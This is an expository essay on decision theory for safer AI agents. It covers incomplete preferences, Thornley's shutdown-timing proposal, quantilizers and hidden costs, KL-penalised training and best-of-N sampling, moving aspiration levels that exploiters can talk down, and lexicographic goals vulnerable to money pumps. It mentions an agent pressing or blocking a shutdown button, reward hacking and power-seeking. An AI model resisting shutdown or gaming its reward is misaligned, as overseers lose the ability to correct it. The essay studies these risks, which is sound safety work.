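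Petersen compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off for the water, and may do so tomorrow. Wentworth is right that in a single run the agent may look as if it has complete preferences. Over many runs, however, it can choose in ways that no single ranking explains, even one with ties. It may sometimes take the sunny flat and sometimes the quiet one with a $100 bonus, but never the quiet flat without the bonus when the bonus is available. If it were indifferent between the sunny flat and the quiet one with the bonus, it would have to prefer the sunny flat to the quiet one without the bonus, but when offered only those two, it may take either.

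Options that the agent hadn't imagined can reduce this freedom, because the rule may exclude an option that is worse than one the agent passed up earlier. But Petersen proves that if the options fall into separate groups, and the agent can compare options only within a group, at least as many options as there are groups always remain open to arbitrary choice.

The disagreement matters for Thornley's proposal to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. He wants a system to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that it won't spend resources to influence the timing. Wentworth worried that such a system could settle on and carry out a plan that includes pressing the shutdown button or preventing people from pressing it. Petersen answered that the proposal contains further conditions to prevent this, but had not yet worked out how an agent would behave under those conditions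 and the new rule together.

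## Choosing at random among good options

A quantilizer chooses at random among good options even when it knows which one scores highest, unlike someone who tosses a coin because they can't compare two flats. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in 2015 as a safer alternative to AI systems that maximise expected utility, because designers tend to leave things out of a utility function. In an example from MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's 2016 paper on the idea, a maximiser told to make money on the stock market doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash.

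### Drawing from the best fifth

A quantilizer needs a utility function, a fraction q and a reference distribution, which gives each action a probability. This distribution might describe how likely a person in the agent's place would be to take each action. The quantilizer then chooses in three steps.

1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Go down the ranking from the top until the actions' reference probabilities add up to q. If the last action would take the total past q, count only as much of its probability as fits.
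3. Draw one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probability counted for each.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the reference distribution. As q approaches 0, it takes the best action that has any reference probability.

Suppose ten actions have utilities 1 through 10, and each has a reference probability of 0.1. With q = 0.2, the quantilizer picks the action with utility 9 or the one with utility 10 with equal probability, so it averages 9.5. A maximiser gets 10 and an imitator averages 5.5.

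MIRI describes quantilizing as a way of formalising satisficing. But the threshold agent accepts any action above a fixed level of utility, while the quantilizer accepts the best fifth of the actions people might take, however high or low the utilities of those actions are. If all ten utilities were a hundred times larger, the quantilizer would still choose between the top two actions.

### A limit on hidden costs

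Let each action a have a cost c(a), zero or more, that the utility function leaves out. Write D(a) for the action's reference probability and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions it draws from have a total reference probability of q, so dividing by q makes their probabilities add up to 1. Every other action has probability 0. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

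Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the reference distribution, or 5 times when q = 0.2. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions have hidden costs.

Suppose this guarantee must hold for every possible cost function. A rule that took some action a with probability above D(a)/q would break the guarantee if that action carried all the cost, so each action's probability can be at most D(a)/q. To maximise expected utility within these limits, an agent should give the best action as much probability as its limit allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer does exactly this, so it maximises expected utility subject to the constraint on hidden cost.

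Now let the action worth 10 hide a cost of 100.

| Agent | Average stated utility | Expected hidden cost | Utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 10 | 100 | −90 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.2 | 9.5 | 50 | −40.5 |
| Imitator | 5.5 | 10 | −4.5 |

The quantilizer does much better than the maximiser and much worse than the imitator. Its expected cost is exactly five times the imitator's, which is within the guarantee but still large, because the imitator's expected cost is itself large. If the hidden cost were only 4, the quantilizer would do best, scoring 7.5 compared with 6 for the maximiser and 5.1 for the imitator. In this example, it beats both whenever the hidden cost is between 1 and 10.

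The guarantee also assumes that the utility function errs by leaving out costs. Suppose the action worth 1 has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the action worth 10 has a hidden cost of 1,000. For the imitator these cancel out. But the quantilizer never takes the first action and takes the second action half the time, so it averages −490.5. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if hidden costs and benefits can both be unlimited, only imitation guarantees anything. If only the benefits can be unlimited, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximising, rather than from a quantilizer between the two. Quantilizing has the best guarantee when hidden benefits are limited and hidden costs are not.

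### Does tossing a coin ever beat the best action?

The quantilizer follows a dominated strategy if judged by its stated utility alone, because it averages 9.5 when it could get 10. Icard's *Why Be Random?* (2019) gives the general argument that the expected utility of a random choice is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the actions it might pick, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Randomising can be harmless when the best actions are tied, but it never increases expected utility.

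The quantilizer can do better when judged by utility minus an unknown cost, as it does when the top action has a hidden cost of 4. But an expected-utility maximiser can also account for hidden costs if it has a probability for each possible cost. It subtracts each action's expected cost from its utility and takes the action with the highest result, and no random choice does better by the maximiser's own probabilities.

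Suppose this maximiser believes there is a 5% chance that the 10 carries a hidden loss of 100, and that the other actions carry none. The expected value of the 10 is then 5, so the maximiser takes the 9, while the quantilizer averages 7. If the maximiser instead puts the chance at 0.5%, the expected value of the 10 is 9.5 and the maximiser takes it. Its choice depends on whether the probability is above or below 1%, and designers can rarely estimate the chance of an unforeseen disaster that precisely. The quantilizer doesn't require this estimate, though designers who have a good one should use it.

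Whether randomising helps also depends on where the harm is likely to be. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and their co-authors studied quantilizers whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. They concede that randomising would achieve nothing if these errors fell at random, but it helps when they fall exactly where a maximiser would go. They compare it to shuffling a list before using a sorting method that is fast on most lists and very slow on a few, in case someone has supplied one of those few.

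Icard accepts randomising when an agent has run out of time to think and the best option it has found is a random one. Icard also accepts it when memory is limited. For example, a driver who passes many stop signs and wants to skip about one in ten, but can't remember what they did at the last one, does better by skipping each with a probability of 0.1 than by always stopping or always skipping. An agent without these limitations has neither reason to randomise.

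### Preferring the coin toss to either side

The designers could instead have the agent compare options by their worst case. Suppose all it knows about hidden costs is that they average at most 0.4 under the reference distribution. Since each action has a reference probability of 0.1, one action could have a cost of 4 if the others had none. Choosing the 10 for certain is then worth at least 6, and choosing the 9 for certain at least 5. Choosing between them with equal probability is worth at least 7.5 on average, because the agent takes the action with the hidden cost at most half the time. Including the 8, with all three equally likely, raises this minimum to 7.67.

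This agent prefers the 10 to the 9, but prefers a coin toss between them to the 10. That violates Independence, which requires the agent to keep its preference for the 10 over the 9 when each is mixed with an equal chance of the 10. Mixing the 10 this way gives a sure 10, and mixing the 9 gives the coin toss, so the agent should prefer the sure 10. It reverses that preference, so Gustafsson's pump for the weak version of Independence can work on it.

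Suppose that before the agent tosses the coin, an exploiter offers to let it swap the 9 for the 10 if the coin selects the 9. An agent that reconsiders its options after the toss would swap, so it would be certain to end up with the 10, which lowers its guarantee from 7.5 to 6. Before the toss, it would give up as much as 1.5 units of utility to cancel the offer, although it could have kept the coin toss without giving up anything by refusing to swap.

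A quantilizer avoids this loss if it draws an action at random and carries it out whatever happens. Like a resolute chooser, it then does something it would reject if it reasoned afresh.

### Padding the list

The quantilizer depends on its reference distribution, so anyone who can change that distribution can change what the agent does. Suppose someone adds ten worthless actions to the original ten, and all twenty are equally likely. The best fifth now consists of four actions, worth 7, 8, 9 and 10. The average value of the agent's choice falls from 9.5 to 8.5, even though it never takes any of the worthless actions.

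An exploiter can also use padding to take things from the agent. Suppose it offers the agent one way to keep ten paperclips and nine different ways to give one away. If all ten options are equally likely in the reference distribution and q is 0.2, the agent gives a paperclip away half the time. Each paperclip given away lowers the agent's stated utility, and the exploiter can repeat the offer.

Adding good options can be worse. If someone adds two slight variants of the action that scores 10 and hides a cost of 100, three of the twelve actions now have the top score and the hidden cost. These three make up a quarter of the distribution, and the agent chooses only from the best fifth, so it always takes one of them. The guarantee still holds, but only because the reference distribution's expected cost has risen from 10 to 25.

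Designers can prevent much of this by weighting each kind of action by how often people take it, instead of counting the entries on a list. Splitting an action into three variants then splits its probability among them, and actions that nobody takes get almost no weight. But a similar problem can arise without an exploiter. Everitt and Krakovna point out that if there are many ways to reach a single situation with a faulty reward, most of the high-scoring plans may lead there, and choosing randomly among them achieves little. So their agent has to choose among plans that get their reward from different situations.

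### Quantilizing again and again

MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the agent faces the ten actions three times in a row, the probability of taking the 10 every time is 1 in 1,000 under the reference distribution. Quantilizing each choice separately raises that probability to 1 in 8, which is 125 times as high.

This is harmless if the cost of each action doesn't depend on what the agent does at the other steps. The expected cost of each step is then at most five times the reference distribution's, and so is the total. But some costs come from combinations of actions, such as mixing three chemicals that are safe separately but explode together. If taking the 10 three times has a hidden cost of 1,000, the imitator's expected cost is 1 and the repeated quantilizer's is 125.

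The agent could quantilize once over all 1,000 three-step plans, drawing one of the best 200 with an expected cost of 5. This is safer, but its total utility averages 23.5, compared with 28.5 for the agent that quantilizes at each step. It also has to carry out the plan it draws, even if the second step calls for a 7 when a 10 is available, because it would lose the safety benefit if it quantilized again after the first step.

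A choice can also affect later ones by creating a successor. Armstrong's satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser because that is an easy way to reach its threshold. MIRI answers that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if handing control to a maximiser is very improbable under the reference distribution. If a person would do so with a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so with a probability of at most one in 100,000. Over 100,000 such decisions, however, it could still happen up to once on average.

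*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that quantilize. It also warns that designers will be tempted to adjust the fraction q, because the results seem to improve until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the ten-action example, lowering q from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the average utility from 9.5 to 10 but doubles the expected hidden cost. The random draw also doesn't by itself remove a tendency to seek power, since *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends its theorems to quantilizers.

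### Rewarding a policy for staying close

Developers of language models commonly use a related method. They begin with a reference model and train it to produce responses that score well on a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate each response. To keep the trained model from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty for the difference between its probabilities and the reference model's. If π(a) is the probability of response a under the trained model, u(a) its score and D(a) its reference probability, training aims to maximise

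Σ π(a)·u(a) − β · Σ π(a)·log[π(a)/D(a)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the two models have the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(u(a)/β) and rescales the products to add up to 1. Gans calls this exponential tilting in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026).

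Under this objective, randomising can rank strictly above always giving the same response. Suppose response A has a score of 1.1 and response B has a score of 1, each has a reference probability of one half, and β is 1. Always giving A incurs a penalty of log 2 (about 0.69), which leaves 0.41. Always giving B incurs the same penalty and leaves 0.31. Tossing a fair coin between them incurs no penalty and leaves 1.05. A therefore ranks above B, but the coin toss ranks above A, which violates Independence in the same way as the worst-case rule. This happens because the penalty depends on the probabilities themselves, so the total isn't the average of any utility function over responses.

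An agent that applied this objective anew at every choice could pay to protect its coin toss. A language model trained this way need not, because the developers apply the objective during training, and afterwards the model draws responses from the policy it has learned. The violation of Independence is in the developers' objective, and we can infer little from it about what the model itself prefers.

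The penalty must apply to the policy as a whole for this to work. Carey explains in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that an agent tends to settle on a single action if it instead adjusts each action's score for how common the action is and picks the highest, which leaves no limit on the harm that the score doesn't measure.

Tilting puts no fixed limit on an action's probability, unlike the quantilizer, which caps it at D(a)/q. In the ten-action example, if β is set so that each extra unit of utility doubles an action's probability, the action with utility 10 has a probability of about one half, as it does for the quantilizer, but the average utility is 9.0 instead of 9.5. If a scoring mistake then raises the 10 to 20, the quantilizer still takes that action half the time, while the tilted policy takes it 99.9% of the time.

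Gans proves that training on human feedback can amplify errors in the learned reward. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between the measured reward and the true one grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger, and past some point the measured reward keeps rising while quality falls. Methods that learn directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, deteriorate similarly when they let the trained model move further from the reference model.

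### Sampling one and training one

A quantilizer is easy to approximate by sampling. For example, one can draw 100 responses from a language model, score them, and pick one at random from the best 20. Each of the 100 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being picked, so no response becomes more than five times as likely as it was in the reference model. This is exactly the limit a perfect quantilizer guarantees, although the average score is slightly lower. A much smaller q than the 0.2 used here needs many more samples.

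Developers more often use best-of-N, which draws N responses and takes the highest-scoring one. By the same reasoning, it makes no response more than N times as likely as a single draw would. In the ten-action example, the best of five draws averages 8.8 and equals 10 about 41% of the time. Raising N makes the method behave more like a maximiser.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that best-of-N is vulnerable when the reward model is accurate only on typical responses, because a large N produces unusual ones. It proposes subtracting a penalty that is small for typical responses and large for unusual ones, then choosing the response with the highest corrected score. This is closer to the maximiser that estimates hidden costs than to a quantilizer. It works only if the penalty is large where the reward model is wrong. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*,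 compares training, selecting among outputs and rewriting prompts in a small example with exact probabilities. The behaviour each method favours depends on where the scoring error is, so a defence that works for one method may fail for another.

Training a quantilizer is harder than sampling from one, and the experiments are small. Everitt, Krakovna and their co-authors tested agents on a grid of 25 tiles. Good tiles gave a reward of 0.9 and empty ones 0.1, while one faulty tile appeared to give 1 but was worth nothing. Q-learning, a standard method that mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, spent nearly all its time on the faulty tile. The quantilizers each picked a random tile from those whose apparent reward passed a threshold, then stayed on it. All three thresholds tested excluded the empty tiles, so an even draw from the remaining tiles would have produced the averages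 in the last column.

| Good tiles | True reward, Q-learning | True reward, quantilizers | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.049 to 0.378 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.504 to 0.621 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.666 to 0.765 | 0.72 |

The quantilizers did better in every case, but individual runs varied widely, and with one good tile they did worse than an even random draw. The algorithm visits every tile before choosing one, and the paper leaves a practical version for future work.

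Carey trained quantilizers by having small neural networks imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations of three tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a simulated leg hop, and playing video pinball. Each task had a flawed measure of success. For hopping, it was how far the leg leaned forward, and a system trained to maximise that measure leaned forward and fell over. By the true measure, the quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on hopping, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The abstract's claim that quantilizing outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, not to hopping, where quantilizing worked best.

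Nobody seems to have published a trained quantilizer at the scale of a modern language model. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as a theoretical tool more than a design someone could build. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter brought up quantilizers in 2026, the reply was that how to train one is an open problem.

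## Aspiration levels and reference points that move

A quantilizer's standard shifts when someone changes the list of actions it draws from. For other agents, what counts as good enough depends on what they hold or have recently received. An exploiter who controls what such an agent receives may be able to move its standard.

### Keeping what you have

Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, proposed that people judge options against a reference point, often what they already have, and that losses weigh more than gains. A change of reference point can then reverse a preference. Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, describe an experiment in which Jack Knetsch randomly gave people either a coffee mug or a chocolate bar. When he let them swap a few minutes later, they showed a marked tendency to keep what they had.

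Suppose an agent counts each paperclip or staple it gains as 1 and each one it loses as −2, relative to what it currently holds. It won't swap a paperclip for a staple, because 1 − 2 is negative, and it won't swap a staple for a paperclip for the same reason. To an observer this looks like a preferential gap, although the agent can rank all its options from any one position.

Nobody can money-pump this agent, even if it never looks beyond the next swap. A money pump would be a series of swaps that returns the agent to its starting position minus a fee. If money counts as another item, the agent loses at least as much of each item over the series as it gains. Losses count double, so the scores of the swaps add up to less than zero. At least one swap must therefore have a negative score, and the agent would refuse it.

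But loss aversion can make the agent miss a sure gain. Suppose it has 20 paperclips and 20 staples, and knows it will be offered two swaps. In the first, it would give two paperclips for three staples, and in the second, two staples for three paperclips. Accepting both would leave it with 21 of each. But with losses counted double, each swap scores 3 − 4 = −1. After the first swap, the agent would judge the second from its new position and refuse it. It can foresee this, so it refuses the first swap too. If it had kept its original position as the reference point, it would have accepted both.

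### Three swaps that each look like a gain

In Tversky and Kahneman's theory, people are also less sensitive to each further gain or loss, so losing a second paperclip hurts less than losing the first. Munro and Sugden show that this can outweigh loss aversion and produce a cycle. Their example uses two goods, here paperclips and staples, with these scores:

| Change | Paperclips | Staples |
|---|---|---|
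| Gain two | 13 | 17 |
| Gain one | 12 | 9 |
| Lose one | −13 | −10 |
| Lose two | −14 | −18 |

The agent starts with one paperclip and three staples. Swapping a staple for a paperclip scores 12 − 10 = 2, so it makes that swap twice and has three paperclips and one staple. Swapping two paperclips for two staples then scores 17 − 14 = 3, so it accepts and is back where it began. It scored 24 for gaining two paperclips one at a time, but lost only 14 for giving up both at once. An exploiter can charge a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle.

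Munro and Sugden replace this part of the theory with a ban on such cycles. If an agent is willing to make a series of swaps, judging each from what it holds at the time, it must not then strictly prefer to swap the result for what it started with. One simple case of a formula they give satisfies the ban. An agent with r₁ paperclips and r₂ staples accepts x₁ and x₂ in exchange if

½(r₁/x₁ + r₂/x₂) ≤ 1.

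With ten of each, it refuses to swap for 20 paperclips and five staples, because the left-hand side is 1.25. With 20 paperclips and five staples, it refuses to swap for ten of each for the same reason. So it tends to keep what it has. The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, so every swap it accepts leaves x₁x₂ at least as large as r₁r₂. No series of swaps can therefore leave it with what it started with minus something.

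Munro and Sugden say they know of no evidence that people go round cycles like the one in the table. They also prove that a trader that obeys the ban and takes a reasonable share of the available gains at each step approaches positions it wouldn't want to trade away. This holds even if the trader never foresees how its reference point will change. *On money pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) gives a more general analysis and shows that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps.

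### Wanting whatever you lack

The opposite reference effect is much easier to exploit. Suppose you would pay up to $50 to move from the quiet flat to the sunny one and, once there, up to $50 to move back. An exploiter charges you $10 for each move. After two moves you are back in the quiet flat with $20 less, which is worse than where you started, whichever flat you judge from.

Your preferences are never cyclic at any one time, but they do change. Gustafsson's argument assumes that they don't, so it doesn't apply directly. Foresight also stops this simple version of the pump. If you know that you would pay to come back, you know that moving out would leave you in the quiet flat with $20 less, so you stay.

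The exploiter can then charge you $5 for a promise never to offer the return move. You pay that and the $10 for moving, and end up in the sunny flat with $15 less. You could have had the flat for $10 by moving and then refusing to go back, but you knew you wouldn't refuse.

In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Koszegi and Rabin (2006) set the reference point at what a person recently expected and require that expectation to match what the person then chooses to do. Someone who expects a $1,000 bonus and gets $600 experiences a loss. Without uncertainty, people in the model maximise ordinary utility from consumption, so reference effects don't make them exploitable. The model requires considerable foresight, but Munro and Sugden cite experimental evidence that people fail to predict how owning something will change their preferences.

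### Talking down a level

An aspiration level can move in a similar way. A common rule is

new level = old level + k × (outcome − old level),

where k is between 0 and 1. With k at 0 the level never moves, and with k at 1 it equals the latest outcome.

Suppose an agent wants 100 metres of wire a day, has k = 0.5, and accepts anything within 10% of its level. A supplier who knows this offers 90 metres. The agent accepts, and its level falls to 95. The next day the supplier offers 85.5 metres, and the level falls to 90.25. Each time the agent accepts the lowest offer it will tolerate, its level falls by 5%, so after 14 days the level is 48.8, less than half the original. The agent has received 922 metres in total. With a fixed level and the same tolerance, it would have refused any offer below 90 metres, so 14 accepted offers would have given it at least 1,260 metres.

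A smaller k only delays this. With k = 0.05, the level takes 139 rounds to fall below half.

Removing the 10% tolerance may make things worse. If the agent refuses an offer and gets nothing that day, the rule counts the outcome as zero. Suppose the supplier offers 50 metres on the first day. The agent refuses, its level drops from 100 to 50, and it accepts the same offer on the second day.

It is harder to say what the agent has lost. At every step it accepts something it considers good enough at the time, so it makes no mistake by its current standard, but 49 metres is a failure by its original one. I think the original standard is the right one here, because the agent has only become used to getting less and has learned nothing about wire that would justify lowering its standard.

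### Two players with moving levels

Lowering an aspiration level can also end a deadlock. *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998) studies two satisficers who repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player repeats its last action if the payoff met its aspiration level. Otherwise it may switch, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. The levels follow recent payoffs, with occasional random jumps. If the levels adjust slowly enough and the jumps are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run.

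*Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002) applies the same behaviour to bargaining. One player can split four units equally or try to keep three. The other can refuse the unequal split, in which case both get nothing. In the main simulation, with k = 0.2, the players split equally about 62% of the time, three to one about 37% of the time, and failed to agree 1.5% of the time.

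When Napel varied the players separately, the one whose aspiration level adjusted more slowly got a larger average share. If both players want more than the other will leave them, the one whose level falls faster gives in first. Frequent random jumps in a player's level also helped that player, because an upward jump makes the player challenge a poor deal. But when both players stubbornly repeated actions that had failed, they disagreed more often and earned less in total.

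These results apply to satisficers playing each other. The supplier of wire instead works out how the agent's aspiration level will move and chooses its offers accordingly. Napel suggests that people playing against satisficing machines of this kind might discover how to exploit them.

### When success raises the level

The rule can raise the level as well as lower it. If every outcome is 10% above the level and k is 0.5, the level rises by 5% a round and more than doubles in 15 rounds. After 100 rounds, an agent that began by wanting ten paperclips wants 1,315. It has a definite target each round, but no number of paperclips will satisfy it permanently.

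The rule doesn't cause this growth by itself. The level is a weighted average of the starting level and past outcomes, so it can't exceed the highest of them. An agent that wants 10 paperclips and receives 12 every day raises its level to 11, then 11.5, and approaches 12. If it doesn't try to get more once it is satisfied, its goal stays limited.

If the agent instead sets each new aspiration level 10% above its last outcome, every success leaves it dissatisfied, and its demands stop growing only when it can't get any more. Calling such a goal limited would be misleading, since the limit affects only how fast those demands grow.

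A higher level can also change an agent's attitude to risk. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* cites research on foraging animals, which tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect to get less than they need, and reliable ones otherwise. An agent that maximises its chance of reaching its level prefers 12 paperclips to a coin toss for 20 or nothing when that level is 10. If it receives 16 one day and k is 0.5, its level rises to 13, so 12 paperclips are no longer enough and it prefers the toss.

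### Climbing until nothing more is feasible

The economist Reinhard Selten and his colleague Heinz Sauermann published aspiration adaptation theory in 1962. In this theory, people raise their aspiration levels while making a single decision. *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (Selten, 2011) describes, as an example, a decision-maker who has two goals, profit and market share, and no way to trade one off against the other.

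1. If the current pair of levels is infeasible, lower one of them step by step until the pair is feasible.
2. Raise the more urgent level by one step if that is feasible, and otherwise try the other.
3. When neither level can rise any further, carry out the plan.

This process has no built-in upper limit. With a single goal, it reaches the highest feasible level, provided every level below it is also feasible, and a maximiser would choose the same level. With two goals, it stops where neither can improve without a sacrifice in the other, and the starting point and the order of urgency determine which such point it reaches. Selten's decision-maker therefore doesn't use a utility function but still takes any improvement it can find.

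In *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation*, Selten (2008) tested the theory with people who ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods. They mostly changed their aspiration levels as the theory predicts. Many reached a point where their levels hardly moved for several periods, and these people tended to earn more than the rest. People who understood the market better may have had less reason to change their levels, so this doesn't show that stable levels cause success. Some participants abandoned a stable position to look for a more profitable one, which the theory doesn't predict.

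### A level that nothing can reach

Simon let aspiration levels fall because a searcher with too high a level might never stop. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* shows this in simulations of a learner that repeatedly chooses among eight options. Each option pays 1 or 0 with a fixed probability that the learner doesn't know. The learner scores each option by

(share of past choices) × (average reward so far − level),

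and takes the one with the highest score. If some option is above the level, the learner sticks with such options and favours those it has tried most. If every option is below the level, a small share of past choices makes the negative score smaller, so the learner keeps going back to options it has neglected.

The learner did well when the level was halfway between the best and second-best options, but setting it there requires knowing how good those options are. When the level was 1, which almost no option can reach, the learner never settled on one, and its total loss compared with always taking the best option grew in proportion to the number of choices. For example, if two options pay off 90% and 50% of the time, their shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.5. The scores balance when the learner takes the worse option one time in six, so it keeps doing that indefinitely.

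The study then let the learner lower its aspiration level as evidence accumulated. If the best option so far has paid off 60% of the time and the only other option 40%, the adjusted level depends on how often the learner has tried the worse option.

| Trials of the worse option | Adjusted level |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.60 |

After only a few trials, the option that looks worse might be the better one, so the aspiration level stays high and the learner keeps exploring. As that becomes less likely, the level falls towards 0.6 and the learner settles on the best option. In the simulations with a starting level of 1, this adjustment greatly reduced the loss. The study tested only options whose probabilities never change, and it doesn't prove that the adjustment is the best one.

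### Three ways to protect a moving level

Fixing the aspiration level stops the decline and the growth. An agent that maximises its average score from a fixed reference point is also an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. But if the level is fixed too high, a searcher is never satisfied, and if it is fixed too low, the searcher settles for less than it could easily get.

The agent that wants 100 metres of wire can predict that its aspiration level will fall, but foresight alone may not be enough to protect it. If a refusal counts as an outcome of zero, refusing lowers the level even faster than accepting, so the agent must also be able to fix its level in advance. If only the exploiter can fix the level, the exploiter can charge for doing so, just as it can charge for promising not to offer the return move.

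The remaining repair is to let the level respond to information about what is available, and to offers only as far as they carry such information. Pandora's reservation price already works this way. It falls if she learns that the boxes contain less than she thought, but not if she is offered 10 by someone she knows has plenty of 20s. If an agent can predict that its level will fall even though it expects to learn nothing new in the meantime, the level is responding to something other than information.

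A second experiment by Selten suggests that people can learn to make this distinction. Participants ran a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. Those who set only their investments and borrowing took more and more risk while no crisis came. Those who also had to state goals, such as the worst default rates they wanted to be able to survive, kept their risk more nearly level. Selten attributes this to their realising, as they stated the goals, that they had learned nothing about crises from the quiet periods.

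An exploiter who controls every source of information can still mislead the agent. The limit can also fail if an agent that learns it could have a million paperclips raises its aspiration level to match. The adjustment in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* avoids this by recalculating the level from the original each time and never setting it above the original. It also never sets the level below the best average the learner has observed, so poor results from one option can't lower the level while a better option is available. But a single supplier who controls all the options can lower that average too.

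## A capped first goal with a second goal behind it

A goal capped at a fixed level doesn't specify what an agent should do after reaching it. Designers can add a second goal to specify this. An agent that saves wire first secures ten paperclips, and it does so in the way that uses the least wire. An eleventh paperclip would use wire and gain nothing, so the agent doesn't make one. This is a lexicographic preference, named after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

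When the agent knows what each option leads to, the design works. A single number can even represent the ranking. Suppose the agent uses wire in whole metres and never more than 99 of them, and give each outcome the score

100 × (paperclips, up to ten) − (metres of wire).

One more paperclip adds 100, and saving wire can add at most 99, so paperclips always come first. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) explains that such a score exists when the quantities are whole numbers but not when they vary continuously. Then, telling apart all the values of the first quantity uses up the whole number line, leaving no room for the second.

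Probabilities vary continuously, so an agent that averaged the score above would accept a one-percentage-point drop in its chance of making the tenth paperclip to save two metres of wire. To keep its priorities absolute, it has to compare options first by their chance of reaching ten paperclips and then, only if those chances are exactly equal, by the average amount of wire used.

### When success is never certain

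Exact ties are rare. Suppose again that each paperclip has a 1% chance of breaking, so that twelve are enough with probability 99.98%. A thirteenth raises this to 99.9993%, so the agent makes it. It also makes a twentieth, which improves its chances by less than one in a quadrillion, and it carries on until it has used all the wire it was meant to save.

The second goal still counts in choices that don't affect the first. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) give an example in which an agent moves between squares for four steps, and leaving certain squares carries a 10% risk of disaster. From one starting square, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes where the reward is. They concede that ranked objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such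 cases may be less common in practice.

Moral theories that give some duties absolute priority have a similar difficulty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that when a duty applies only with some probability, these theories are in danger of becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. The agent with its twentieth paperclip is an example of the absurdly demanding case.

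### Paying a metre for almost nothing

An agent that compares lotteries by one average, and uses a second only to break ties, satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. Hausner published a proof in 1954 that any agent obeying these three axioms, with or without Continuity, has a utility that is a list of numbers. The agent compares lotteries by the average of the first number, breaks ties by the average of the second, and so on. Shakerinava and colleagues build on this theorem.

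The wire-saving agent breaks Continuity. It prefers ten paperclips with the wire saved to ten with the wire used, and it prefers either to having no paperclips. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes to be better than the middle one. For this agent no gamble is, because each one risks producing no paperclips, while the middle option guarantees ten.

The opposite violation occurs when the agent expects to fail. It ranks success first, failing with the wire saved second, and failing with the wire gone third. But it would rather gamble between success and failing with the wire gone than be sure of failing with the wire saved, however small the chance of success.

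Gustafsson builds a money pump against each violation. In the Lexi-Pessimist Pump, an agent with, say, a 99.9999% chance of getting ten paperclips gives the exploiter a metre of wire to make them certain. It would give up the same metre if its chance were already 99.9999999%, and the exploiter would then have to supply the paperclips only one time in a billion.

In the Lexi-Optimist Pump, the agent starts with no chance of getting its paperclips and gives up a metre for a one-in-a-billion chance. The exploiter can keep repeating this trade. After a hundred trades, the agent has lost a hundred metres and has about one chance in ten million.

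The agent loses something it values in these trades only because its second goal gives it an interest in wire. A step-utility agent with no such interest would make the same trades but lose nothing it cared about.

### Why this is almost a money pump

In an ordinary money pump, the agent pays to end up with something it could have kept for free. Here the agent gives up wire for a slightly better chance, a trade it ranks as good. The proof that nobody can pump an expected-utility maximiser in a finite series of trades also applies to this agent, with pairs of averages in place of single ones, so it never pays for what it could have kept.

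Gustafsson therefore needs another premise, which he calls the Principle of Limit Unexploitability. It forbids paying a fixed amount when you are arbitrarily likely to end up with what you had minus the payment. He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the premise behind the other pumps, but still finds it compelling. In a footnote, he describes a rule that compares lotteries by the probability of the worst outcome, then of the next worst, and so on. The rule violates Continuity but satisfies the other three axioms, and no money pump can inflict a sure loss on an agent who follows it.

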